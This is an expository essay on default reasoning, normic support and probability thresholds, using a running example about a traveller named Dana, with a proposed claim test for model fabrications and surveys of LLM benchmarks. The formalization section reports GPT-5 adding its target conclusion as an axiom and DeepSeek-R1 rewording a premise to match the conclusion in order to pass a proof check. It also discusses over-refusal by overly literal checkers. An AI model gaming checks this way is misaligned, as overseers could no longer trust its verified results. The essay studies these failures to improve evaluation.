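The philosopher Martin Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), argues that a probable claim can lack a kind of support that probability does not measure. In one of his examples, 100 people attend a concert for which the organisers sold one ticket, so 99 of them are gatecrashers. Joe attended, so the probability that he gatecrashed is 99%. Yet most people would hesitate to tell his employer that he did, and courts in many countries would not find against him on this evidence. If the evidence were instead a witness who said she saw Joe climb the fence, the probability might well be lower than 99%, because witnesses lie and make mistakes. But most people would accept her word, and a court could too.

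If the witness says she saw Joe, he can be innocent only if she lied, she was mistaken about what she saw, or something else unusual happened. His innocence would require nothing unusual if the only evidence were the statistics, because somebody in the audience had a ticket and it could as easily be Joe as anyone else.

Smith says the testimony provides *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support when it would take an explanation for the claim to be false despite the evidence. In *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), Smith formalizes this by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. Evidence E gives P normic support if P is true in all the most normal worlds that fit E, which is the same test that System Z applies. For Smith, "normal" doesn't have to mean "frequent". If roadworks delay Tim day after day, but he would otherwise always be home by six, then in a sense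 he is normally home by six, because every late arrival has an explanation.

On Smith's view, a belief without normic support is unjustified, however probable it is. The four outputs about Dana then come apart as follows:

- **She attended the meeting.** If she flew to Oslo for the meeting and was not there, something must have happened. Perhaps she fell ill, or the chair cancelled the meeting. The claim has normic support.
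- **She presented the budget.** If she did not, there is nothing to explain, since nothing in the file singles her out as the presenter. The claim has no support.
- **She attended, although her plane turned back.** Her presence would now need explaining, perhaps by a later flight. The file supports the opposite claim.
- **She did not sit in seat 14C.** She had to sit somewhere, and 14C would need no more explanation than any other seat. The claim has no normic support, though it is probably the likeliest of the four.

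Undercutting defeaters also fit this pattern. If the travel office enters "board meeting" as the purpose of every trip to Oslo, that entry doesn't support the claim that Dana was at the meeting or the claim that she wasn't, because neither her presence nor her absence would need explaining.

The seat claim would also gain support if the file contained her boarding pass for 9A, because her sitting in 14C would then require a misprint or a swap. Smith makes a similar point about Bob, who has one ticket in a local lottery of 100 tickets and another in a national lottery of a million. Both draws are over, but Bob has seen only the local one, on television, and another number won. He may reasonably throw away the local ticket but should keep the national one, even if the chance of an announcer's error makes the local ticket slightly less likely to have lost than the national one.

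If a probability of 99.9999% is not enough for belief, hardly anything may seem to be enough. The philosopher Richard Foley judged the evidence that a lottery ticket will lose to be at least as strong as the evidence that a room one has just left still contains furniture. Smith replies that the lottery evidence is stronger only in that it makes its conclusion more probable. An empty room would need an explanation, such as a very quick burglary, whereas a winning ticket would not.

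### Defaults as probabilities close to one

The paradox depends on a fixed threshold. The philosopher Ernest Adams, and later Judea Pearl, gave defaults a probabilistic reading that has none. In the version used by Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990), the default "if α, normally β" imposes the condition

P(β | α) ≥ 1 − ε

where P(β | α) is the probability of β given α, and ε is a small positive number. A set of defaults entails "if α, normally γ" if making ε small enough forces P(γ | α) as close to 1 as anyone likes. More exactly, for every δ > 0 there must be an ε > 0 such that every probability distribution that satisfies the premises to within ε also gives P(γ | α) ≥ 1 − δ.

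Elementary probability then delivers the core postulates of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. Take "And". If, given α, β fails with a probability of at most ε and so does γ, then at least one of them fails with a probability of at most 2ε, which shrinks to zero along with ε. For cautious monotony, suppose again that β and γ are both normal consequences of α, and that the reasoner learns β:

P(¬γ | α ∧ β) ≤ P(¬γ | α) / P(β | α) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

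This bound also shrinks to zero. For "Or", if γ fails in at most a fraction ε of the α cases and at most a fraction ε of the β cases, then it fails in at most a fraction 2ε of the cases where α or β holds.

The lottery paradox cannot arise here. If each of the 1,000 tickets loses with probability at least 1 − ε, then they all lose with probability at least 1 − 1,000ε, which is above zero when ε is below 0.001. But one ticket is certain to win, so no distribution satisfies all 1,000 defaults when ε is that small, and Goldszmidt and colleagues' consistency test rejects the set. The defaults "Dana did not sit in 1A", "Dana did not sit in 1B" and so on fail the test for the same reason.

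This reading leads to essentially the same conclusions as the six postulates, so it is also too cautious about irrelevant details such as an aisle seat. Goldszmidt and colleagues therefore use only one of the distributions that satisfy the rules, the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the rules allow. In this distribution, a situation becomes less probable with each rule it breaks, so we can again conclude that penguins have wings, as in lexicographic closure.

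### How uncertainty adds up

Few everyday defaults have probabilities anywhere near one. At ordinary values the same arithmetic gives a much weaker guarantee. The probability that at least one of several premises is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false:

P(¬(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ)) ≤ P(¬A₁) + … + P(¬Aₙ)

A conclusion that follows deductively from its premises can be false only if at least one premise is false. With ten premises at 0.95 each, the probability that the conclusion is false could therefore be as high as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. It is that high if the conclusion is true only when all ten premises are, and no two premises are ever false together. The probability that all ten premises are true is about 0.6 if they are independent, and 0.95 if they are always false together. With twenty premises at 0.95 each, the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0.

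Suppose an assistant reconstructs Dana's trip from ten presumptions, such as that she reached the airport on time, checked into her hotel, and attended the meeting. Each may be reasonable and 95% likely to be true, but the account as a whole could still contain an error in half of such cases. A probability threshold of 0.95 would therefore admit every sentence but might not admit the whole account.

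Normic support does not fall in this way as claims are combined. Smith shows that a conjunction has as much of it as its least supported member, because the most normal way for the conjunction to be false is the most normal way for one of its members to be false. The ten presumptions are therefore jointly supported. It follows, as Smith accepts in *Risky belief* (2023), that a person can be justified in believing something that is improbable on the evidence. Fourteen independent presumptions at 0.95, for example, have a joint probability of about 0.49. The probabilist seems to be right that this matters. An assistant that has made fourteen such presumptions should expect at least one to be wrong about half the time, even if it cannot tell which, and a reader who depends on the whole account needs to know this.

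### The case for probability

Probabilists can also ask why anyone would want beliefs that are normally true rather than probably true. A friend who has not heard about the roadworks, and expects Tim at six because he is normally home by then, will be wrong evening after evening. Someone who had counted his arrivals would do better. A probability threshold can also rise with the seriousness of a mistake, as it does in scoring schemes that penalize a model's wrong answers, but a ranking by normality has no obvious way to make this adjustment.

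Smith can grant much of this, because he separates believing a claim from relying on it. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* (2025), he notes that it may be irrational to take a proposition for granted when the stakes are high, even if one has justification for believing it. Someone who needs to know whether Dana was in a building that caught fire should not rely on a default about business travellers. Probability and the consequences of error still govern what to do, but they do not make the odds about a seat a reason to believe that Dana sat elsewhere.

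Normality is also hard to define. Smith offers only a rough outline and leaves the notion of explanation largely unanalysed. John Hawthorne pointed out that the evidence that a healthy person will not soon die of a heart attack looks statistical, like the evidence about a lottery ticket. Smith answers that people think such a death needs a special explanation, but allows that someone in a pessimistic mood might see health as pure chance. Whether the file supports Dana's attendance could then depend on how one thinks about illness. The same vagueness affects any theory of defaults, since somebody has to decide which generalizations describe what is normal.

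If someone flips 100 fair coins, a run of 100 heads needs no more explanation than any other sequence. On Smith's theory, one therefore cannot justifiably believe that the run will not happen, or that the number of heads will fall between 42 and 58, although the probability of that is above 90%. One can justifiably believe only that these things are very likely. Measuring instruments pose a related problem, since random noise in a scale behaves much like a series of coin flips. Smith replies that a scale, unlike a set of coins, has a function. If a reading is far from the true weight, something has interfered with that function, and the interference explains the error.

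He concedes that this support is fragile. One loses the justification on learning of a particular random process that could have badly distorted the reading. In Dana's case, suppose the file adds that border officers in Oslo picked one of the plane's 180 passengers at random and held that person until Wednesday. If the probability that Dana attended was 0.95, it is now about 0.945. But if they had picked her, that would need no special explanation, so her attendance no longer has normic support. An assistant that stopped presuming her attendance for this reason would be overcautious, even though it could still call her attendance very likely.

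The philosophers Goodman and Salow try to avoid such results by letting probability help determine what counts as normal. If we group the coin sequences by their number of heads, the largest groups are the most normal, and we can believe that there will be between 42 and 58 heads. Smith objects by imagining a lottery in which each ticket stands for one sequence. He argues that someone with this belief whose ticket has 59 heads should want to swap it for one with 58, although both have the same chance of winning. Still, he prefers his own theory only tentatively.

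### Leitgeb's stability theory

In *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb keeps the Lockean thesis and lets people combine their beliefs by giving up a threshold fixed in advance. A claim X is *stable* if learning anything compatible with X leaves its probability above one half. If the number of possibilities is finite and X is less than certain, X is stable exactly when each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false combined. The reasoner believes a stable claim X and whatever follows from it. The threshold is then the probability of X, and any claim that does not follow from X falls below that threshold.

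In the lottery, the claim that ticket 1 will lose is not stable, because each of the 999 possibilities in which it is true has a probability of 0.001, which is no greater than the probability that ticket 1 wins. The paradox therefore does not arise. If the probability that Dana attended is 0.95, the claim that she attended is stable, because 0.95 is greater than the 0.05 probability that she did not.

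The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If they are divided only by whether ticket 1 wins, "ticket 1 will lose" is stable at 0.999. Dividing more finely can also remove good conclusions. Suppose the assistant divides the possibilities by Dana's seat, which has no bearing on the meeting, as well as by whether she attended. "She attended and sat in 9A" then has a probability of about 0.005, far below the 0.05 for her absence, so her attendance is no longer stable.

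Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and compares it with one by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly. Their theory dismisses any possibility that is sufficiently less probable than the most probable one. In the lottery all the possibilities are equally probable, so it dismisses none. For each seat, "attended" is 19 times as probable as "absent", so if a ratio of ten is enough, the assistant can dismiss Dana's absence and keep the conclusion. As Douven and Rott recount, Rott calculated how often a random probability distribution would yield informative beliefs under each theory, and it did so much more often under Lin and Kelly's than under Leitgeb's. Like Leitgeb's theory, though, Lin and Kelly's depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the question is only whether Dana sat in 14C, the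 odds are 179 to 1, and the assistant can accept the seat claim.

### Asserting, qualifying and withholding

*Two accounts of assertion* (Smith, 2022) considers a speaker who tells a lottery ticket holder "Your ticket has lost" purely because of the odds. The holder would assume that the speaker had heard the result, and would feel misled on learning otherwise. Some philosophers explain this by a rule that one should assert only what one knows. Smith argues that a weaker rule, which requires only justified belief, explains it equally well, provided that the odds alone do not justify the belief. Similarly, an assistant that said "Dana did not sit in 14C" would suggest that it had seen a seating record. It could avoid suggesting this by saying "Very probably not, since the plane had 180 seats."

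None of these views would let an assistant assert that Dana presented the budget, or that she attended after her plane turned back. It should withhold both claims. The views differ over the other two, if the probability that she attended is 0.95:

| View | "Dana attended the meeting" | "Dana did not sit in 14C" |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean thesis, threshold 0.99 | With "probably" | Outright |
| Lockean thesis, threshold 0.95 | Outright | Outright |
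| Normic support | Outright | With "very probably" |
| Stability theory, considering only the claim in question | Outright | Outright |
| Stability theory, considering attendance and seat together | With "probably" | With "very probably" |
| Lin and Kelly, ratio of ten, considering attendance and seat together | Outright | With "very probably" |

No Lockean threshold can produce the combination in the normic row, because the seat claim is the more probable of the two. Lin and Kelly's theory can produce it from probabilities alone, but only if someone has chosen a suitable way to divide the possibilities, much as someone must supply the rules for a logic of defaults. An assistant does better to use both kinds of information. It can use defaults and defeaters to decide whether it has a reason to make a claim, and probability to decide how firmly to state the claim and whether the stakes allow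 anyone to rely on it. Even where Smith's theory permits a flat "Dana attended", a reader who asked what is in the file could think it records Dana's attendance. Adding "presumably" would prevent that misunderstanding.

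## Testing a model's claims against defaults and defeaters

A default conclusion needs a rule that applies, an established prerequisite and no undefeated defeater. A person, a second model or a program could test a single claim in a model's output against these conditions. The test below is constructed from theories of default reasoning and is not a published method, so the evidence about it comes from studies of its parts.

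1. Isolate one claim. "Dana flew to Oslo and presented the budget" contains two, and they get different results.
2. Check whether the source states the claim or strictly entails it. If it does, return "stated".
3. Otherwise, write down the default that would support the claim, as a general rule that names no individual. If there is no such rule, return "fabrication".
4. Find the passage that establishes the rule's prerequisite. If there is none, the rule does not apply, so return "fabrication".
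5. Search the source and relevant background knowledge for defeaters. These include evidence for the opposite, reasons to distrust the link between the evidence and the claim, and more specific rules that cover the case. Check whether anything defeats each defeater in turn. If one stands, return "defeated".
6. If none stands, return "default conclusion".

Applied to the file about Dana's trip, the test gives these results:

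| Added to the file | Claim | Default | Prerequisite in the file? | Defeater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Somebody flew on Monday | Not needed | – | – | Stated |
| Nothing | Dana attended the meeting | People who fly to a meeting normally attend it | Yes | None | Default conclusion |
| Nothing | Dana presented the budget | None | – | – | Fabrication |
| Nothing | Dana attended Wednesday's workshop | People who travel to a workshop normally attend it | No | – | Fabrication |
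| Her plane turned back | Dana attended the meeting | As above | Yes | The plane's return | Defeated |
| Her plane turned back, and she has a boarding pass for an evening flight | Dana attended the meeting | As above | Yes | The plane's return, which the boarding pass defeats | Default conclusion |
| Nothing | Dana did not sit in seat 14C | None, only a base rate | – | – | Fabrication |

"Fabrication" is a harsh label for the seat claim, which is very probably true. The rule "passengers normally do not sit in 14C" does not justify the claim, because the rule fails Martin Smith's test: an exception to it would need no explanation. The label applies only to the flat assertion, not to "Dana very probably did not sit in 14C".

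An assistant can't decide what to answer just from knowing that a claim is defeated, so a program should then test the opposite claim. If the plane turned back, "Dana did not attend" passes as a default conclusion. If instead the travel office enters "board meeting" for every trip to Oslo, neither claim passes.

A prerequisite can itself be a default conclusion. "Dana met the chair in Oslo" depends on the inference that she attended, so the meeting can never count as stated, and anything that defeats that inference also counts against the meeting.

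The search in step 5 resembles part of a proof in defeasible logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) applies a version of this logic to legal obligations and permissions.

### Rules that the model makes up

A model that can fabricate a claim can also fabricate a rule to support it, such as "People who fly to board meetings normally present the budget." This rule is general and names nobody, and the file establishes its prerequisite. If the test accepts the rule, the budget claim passes as a default conclusion even though the rule is fabricated.

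Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this behaviour in a stricter setting in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*. They gave 303 short reasoning problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write the premises as formal axioms and then prove or disprove a conclusion from them in Lean, a language with software that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from the axioms but not that the axioms match the English.

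When models wrote the axioms and the proof in one pass, they rarely invented axioms. In some runs, they were given the answer to prove and a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Even then, they tended to report failure when the premises did not support that answer. Of the 124 proofs that reached a wrong definite answer across all the one-pass runs, 95 used faithful axioms.

The result changed when the researchers fixed the axioms first and then asked for the proof. GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 attempts, two of which were on faulty problems. In 59 of the other 105, it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove. In 13, it added an axiom with no basis in the premises or in common sense, and in 17 it added common knowledge that the premises left out.

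Kim and colleagues count those 17 as unfaithful, though they call them more ambiguous than the rest. That is reasonable for a logic exercise, where the premises are supposed to be complete. But when someone reads a company file, the defaults come from common knowledge, so a check that rejected every added axiom would reject the rule about people who fly to meetings along with the invented ones.

Comparing the two steps revealed GPT-5's additions but could not reveal DeepSeek-R1's errors, because DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first step and used the same mistranslations in the second. In one problem, the premises stated where an event was held and that someone had won at that place, and the question was whether the person had won at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, found no proof, added the conclusion as an axiom, and then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1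 reworded the premise to be identical to the conclusion and reported the conclusion as true, although its reasoning included the remark that this "would make the theorem trivial".

These results suggest two precautions. The first is to ask the model for the defaults before showing it the claim. If asked what normally follows when someone flies to a meeting, a model would surely mention attendance and probably not the budget. The second is to apply Smith's test to the rule itself, because the invented rule about budgets fails that test.

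A person can also approve the rules. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool in which users explore a scenario by adding facts, assumptions and rules in plain English. A language model translates each addition, the user sees the exact formal version before it takes effect, and a separate program works out what follows. Users can still approve a false rule, but those who know the subject have a chance to catch it.

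### How far to search for defeaters

A default conclusion needs only the absence of a *known* defeater, so the model doesn't have to check everything that might have happened in Oslo on Tuesday, which no search could do. But the file is finite, so a model that overlooks the sentence about the plane has made a mistake.

Safety engineers face the same problem with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system will operate safely. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching these arguments for defeaters to counter confirmation bias, and compares this to searching the system itself for hazards. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, note that the search depends on expert judgment and creativity. They had language models propose defeaters for two systems, and the models found some that experts already knew of and some that were feasible but unforeseen.

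A possible defeater gives an engineer enough to investigate, but possibility alone does not defeat a claim about Dana. Any model can list ways she could have missed the meeting, such as falling ill, getting stuck in a lift or going to the wrong building. Every default allows exceptions, so a model can always produce such a list, and if the items on it counted as defeaters, no default conclusion would survive. Step 5 should therefore accept a defeater only if there is evidence that it applies to this case. A model that skips this requirement will over-refuse while appearing careful.

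### Conflicts between defaults

If two defaults conflict and neither is more specific, step 5 needs a policy. A sceptical policy returns "defeated" both for "Nixon was a pacifist" and for its opposite. If someone has ranked the rules, the higher-ranked one wins. In *LOGicalThought* (2025), a language model writes rules for a reasoning engine called ErgoAI, labels them, and declares which override which, for example that the penguin rule overrides the bird rule. Readers can check these priorities, but the model still chooses them and could invent a priority as easily as a rule.

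Even when the rules are ranked, there is more than one way to compare arguments that use several of them. Suppose one argument starts from a rumour and ends with a very reliable rule, while the opposing argument uses fairly reliable material throughout. Under the *last-link* principle, which compares the final defeasible rules, the first argument is stronger. Under the *weakest-link* principle, which compares the least reliable parts, the second is stronger. The same file can therefore give different results, so anyone who builds a claim test has to choose a principle and state which one it uses.

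### Handing the inference to a logic engine

Several systems use the language model only to supply or translate the material, and a separate program searches for conclusions. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had a model construct a network of arguments about a claim, then used a formal method to evaluate the network. A user who disagrees with the result can see which arguments produced it and contest them.

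Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, measured how much an engine adds. They used answer set programming, a rule language in which one can write defaults directly:

attends(X) ← flew(X), not diverted(X)

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive diverted(X), so X attends unless something shows that the plane turned back. A language model translates a problem from English into rules like this one. A solver computes their consequences, and the model either accepts the output or rewrites the rules.

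Ishay and Lee ran five models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek on two benchmarks of default reasoning. MultiLogicNMR covers defaults, exceptions and conflicts between rules. Its questions are either sceptical, about what holds in every acceptable set of beliefs, or credulous, about what holds in at least one. BoardgameQA contains contradictory information with explicit priorities. For comparison, they also replaced the solver with an SMT solver, which checks whether formulas of ordinary logic can be true together and cannot directly express "unless". The table gives average accuracy in percent.

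| Setup | MultiLogicNMR, sceptical | MultiLogicNMR, credulous | BoardgameQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.0 | 52.9 | 84.7 |
| Model with answer set solver and a short language guide | 90.5 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Model with answer set solver, no guide | 92.9 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| Model with SMT solver, no guide | 35.8 | 35.0 | 60.1 |

On MultiLogicNMR, the answer set solver raised accuracy by about 30 points, while the SMT solver lowered the same models' accuracy almost to chance (33.3%). With the SMT solver, the models answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the sceptical questions, although that was the right answer to only about a third. A literal checker that accepts only what strictly follows will decline most questions that a default would answer, even when the text states the default explicitly.

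The answer set solver did not improve overall results on BoardgameQA. Ishay and Lee attribute this mainly to the stated priorities, which let a model resolve each conflict with a fixed procedure, and add that the models may have seen the benchmark in training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores for models without a solver are out of date. The gap between the two solvers reflects a difference between the logics, so it should stay relevant for longer.

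A solver also cannot detect that its rules are wrong. In this study, between 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 37% (DeepSeek V3) of the outputs a model had accepted were incorrect. On three sets of logic puzzles, letting the models revise their programs cut the number that failed to compile from 360 to 18. But the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because compilation errors had hidden some of the mistakes in meaning.

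*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists typical translation errors. Models read more into a statement than it contains, fit the formula to common cases, or omit part of the statement. Omissions are especially harmful with defaults. If the model drops "not diverted(X)" from the rule above, the default becomes a strict rule, and it follows that Dana attends the meeting even though her plane turned back.

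Some translation choices have no single right answer. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that every formalization depends on a vocabulary, its intended meanings, and a background theory. For example, the translator has to choose between the loose and strict readings of "flew to Oslo", and that choice determines, before the engine runs, whether the plane's return is a defeater or a contradiction.

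Leaving the inference to the model avoids translation, but models have done parts of it poorly. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models answer set programs to work through by themselves. The models did fairly well at judging whether a single statement follows from a program and whether a proposed set of beliefs is acceptable, but struggled to compute an acceptable set from scratch.

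### How well models reason with defaults

Much of the evidence on models' own default reasoning is recent, and older results are weak evidence about current systems. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The patterns use *generics*, sentences such as "birds fly" that state a general rule without "all" or "most". They include the Nixon diamond, the penguin as an exception to "birds fly", and the dog that has only three legs but is presumably still hairy. Each pattern had 20 questions, plus 20 matching ones with invented words, such as whether Sue lives in the ocean if she is a "zarpie" and zarpies live in the ocean. The best models did very well on the 15 question types with uncontroversial answers, with Claude 3 Opus answering 96.5% correctly, Claude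 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and an early GPT-4 93.5%.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, often made them worse. Among models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 points on average. The effect varied widely. Llama 2 Chat 70B lost 42 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost none, while two versions of GPT-4o gained 5 and 17. The researchers read wrong answers from three models and found four recurring errors:

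- treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly"
- demanding deductive proof when the question asked for a defeasible inference
- rejecting a generic because it might not be true of most cases
- reasoning sensibly at each step and then giving an answer that did not match

Demanding proof is literalism again, and rejecting a generic for lack of a clear majority confuses a default with a high probability.

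A second experiment showed that many models did not separate defaults from strict rules. Given that cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, one can defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute, but this does not follow deductively. On questions of this form, the 28 models averaged 80.5% when asked about defeasible inference, but only 25.1% when asked whether the conclusion deductively follows, because they mostly answered yes. In step 2 of the claim test, this error would put default conclusions under "stated", so the assistant would never search for defeaters.

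Unlike that study, which presented all the information in each question at once, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reveals one fact per turn, as in a conversation. A program builds a network of default rules about invented things, so that a model can't rely on what it has learned about real ones, such as penguins. After each fact, the program asks whether a hypothesis follows. In conversations about defaults, it also asks whether the new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference. A formal procedure computes the correct answers. The researchers tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, on 900 conversations.

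Nearly all the models were better at responding to facts that supported a hypothesis than to facts that defeated it. Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns on which a model had just said that the hypothesis followed. GPT-5.1 then answered correctly about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the hypothesis, but only 3.5% of the time when the next fact defeated it. This gap was the largest, but five of the ten configurations had gaps of more than 50 percentage points on default reasoning. The gaps were usually smaller when the rules concerned properties that subclasses inherit from classes.

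The researchers call this confirmation bias. The gap alone does not show that a model is sticking to its earlier answer, since a model that ignored defeaters altogether, or answered yes too often, would produce the same gap. Rerunning the claim test on the complete file without showing the earlier answer can help if that answer is the cause, but it won't help if the model can't apply defeaters.

Several models labelled a defeater correctly but still kept the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis on only 20.3% of the same turns. A program could use the model's label to withdraw the conclusion. However, the labels depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact first, Gemma-4-31B's label accuracy fell from 97.0% to 26.4%.

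Extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to less than one. Reasoning before answering does not close the gap in every model, since GPT-5-mini also does this and still had a gap of 67 points. The Qwen3-32B result contrasts with the earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning makes default inference worse. However, the older models were told to think aloud, whereas Qwen3-32B has a built-in thinking mode, and the tasks also differ. The losses from 2025 are therefore a poor reason to turn off reasoning in current models.

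A model should also keep its answer when new information is irrelevant. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer on 36% of turns that had no bearing on the hypothesis, and GPT-5.1 did so on fewer than 1%. However, GPT-5.1 also tended to keep its answer when the new information was a real defeater.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) splits default reasoning into 12 tasks with 1,440 problems and checks the answers with an argumentation engine. The engine follows ASPIC⁺, which recognizes attacks on a premise as well as rebutting and undercutting attacks. Steps 4 and 5 of the claim test also cover these attacks. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4% of the problems, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

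In the task closest to step 5, the model must explain why a claim lacks support and identify the defeaters responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5% of these problems completely, although it scored 93.6% with partial credit. Finding one of two defeaters is enough to return "defeated", so a partial diagnosis often gives the right result, but it can cause an error later. Suppose Dana's plane turned back and the chair also cancelled the meeting. If the assistant noticed only the plane's return, it would wrongly restore the withdrawn conclusion after seeing a boarding pass for the evening flight.

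Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems that used the last-link principle and 71.8% of those that used weakest-link. The two sets contain different problems, so the difference may not be due to the principle alone. Some models did better under weakest-link on particular tasks.

Models can learn some of these skills. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with rewards from the engine, which raised the model's success on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the model changes a set of arguments to produce a required result, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. Success on tasks that require analysing arguments or writing them formally rose much less, from 16.4% to 26.6%. The trained model also gained one or two points on some outside tests in ordinary language. But Belief-R tests whether a model revises a conclusion when new evidence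 calls for it, and the model almost never did so before or after training.

### How far an exception should reach

When a default fails in one case, someone has to decide which other cases fail with it. Suppose the company's assistant has presumed that Dana and a colleague on the same plane attended the meeting, and Dana then tells it that the plane turned back. The useful exception covers all passengers whose planes turned back. An exception for Dana alone would leave the assistant presuming that the colleague attended, while an exception for all business travellers would stop it from presuming that any of them attend their meetings.

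Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tested whether models can write such exceptions. Each problem gives a default and several worlds of 9 to 12 objects, in which some objects break the default. The model must write one formula that picks out the abnormal objects in all the worlds, so that the default holds for the rest. A formula could pass by calling everything abnormal, but then the default would never apply. Batzoglou therefore also counted how many more exceptions each formula makes than the minimum a solver found, and tested the formula on five new worlds for each problem. Eleven models attempted 600 problems between January and March 2026. The table shows three of the models.

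| Model | Valid on the worlds shown | Valid on new worlds | Extra exceptions per world shown | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 65.9 |

Formula size is roughly the number of symbols in a formula. GPT-5.4 made the fewest unnecessary exceptions, but its long formulas tended to treat the objects case by case and often failed on new worlds. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote short formulas that made more unnecessary exceptions but held up better on new worlds. Formulas that were valid on both sets typically made about one more unnecessary exception per world on the new worlds. Each unnecessary exception is a lost default conclusion. The new worlds were not designed to be harder than the original sets, which included worlds Batzoglou had added to rule out shortcuts.

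*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) illustrates how broad an exception should be with a penguin that contradicts the rule that birds fly. Exempting only that penguin is too narrow, because the theory still predicts that the next penguin flies. Exempting all birds is too broad. Exempting penguins is right, but the example stipulates this, since one observed penguin would not be enough to establish it.

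Their tasks use a biological database, the Gene Ontology, which records what genes and their products do. In the revision tasks, a theory makes a prediction that an observation contradicts, and the model has to add an exception. Write E(D) for everything that the original theory D predicts, q for the contradicted prediction, and D′ for the theory after the change. A checking program accepts a change of the permitted form if

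q ∉ E(D′) and E(D) \ {q} ⊆ E(D′).

The theory must stop predicting q and keep all its other predictions. It does not have to predict the opposite of q, so an exception that only blocks the default is enough. The same condition would suit an assistant that learns of a defeater. The assistant should withdraw the claim about Dana's attendance but keep the claim that she packed a bag.

The researchers ran six models on 336 tasks, of which 36 were revisions and the rest asked for a missing fact or rule. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 with both a direct prompt and a more structured one. The other four models failed 1,054 times in total, but only 36 of those failures were usable but wrong answers. In the rest, the model broke the required format or ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, solved 133 tasks with the direct prompt and all 336 with the structured one. No usable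 revision removed a prediction that should have stayed.

Simple programs also solved all 336 tasks, so the perfect scores are little evidence of how models choose the scope of an exception. Every condition in the dataset's more than three million rules concerns a single named entity, and the revision tasks do not require an exception to cover any other case. An exception for the one observed penguin therefore passes. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that the checking program does catch overly broad exceptions. They wrote one that removed the contradicted prediction in all 36 revision tasks, and the program rejected it in 34 because it also removed other predictions.

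To catch exceptions that are too narrow, they propose a stricter condition. Let T be the other predictions that should fall together with q, such as the flight of the second penguin. The program would then accept a change only if the predictions that disappear are exactly the intended ones:

E(D) \ E(D′) = {q} ∪ T

In the example of Dana's flight, q is the prediction that Dana will attend, and T contains the prediction that her colleague will attend. An exception for Dana alone leaves T unchanged, while an exception for all travellers removes predictions outside the set. As of October 2026, Cooper and colleagues were still building tasks that use this condition and had not run any model on them.

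## When scoring rules count inferences as fabrications

The claim test separates default conclusions from fabrications and from defeated claims. Most published hallucination rates come from simpler rules, under which a person or a model labels each claim as supported or hallucinated. Under a literal rule, "Dana attended the meeting" counts as hallucinated, just like the invented budget presentation, so a model that draws good inferences can score worse than one that copies sentences from the source.

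### The dispute over textual entailment

Researchers argued about where to draw this line long before chatbots existed. In 2005, Ido Dagan and colleagues ran a competition in which programs read two short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first. They called this relation *textual entailment* and defined it more loosely than logicians define entailment. The second text followed if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second was most likely true. By this standard, the sentence about Dana's flight entails that she attended the meeting.

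Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, wanted stricter categories. They distinguished four sources of inference, illustrated here with constructed examples:

| Source of the inference | Example |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Dana flew on Monday, so somebody flew on Monday |
| Conventional implicature or presupposition, which particular words carry | "Tuesday's board meeting" takes for granted that the board had planned a meeting for Tuesday |
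| Conversational implicature, which depends on how cooperative people speak | "Some of the directors flew to Oslo" suggests that not all of them did |
| General knowledge of the world | People who fly to a meeting normally attend it, so Dana attended |

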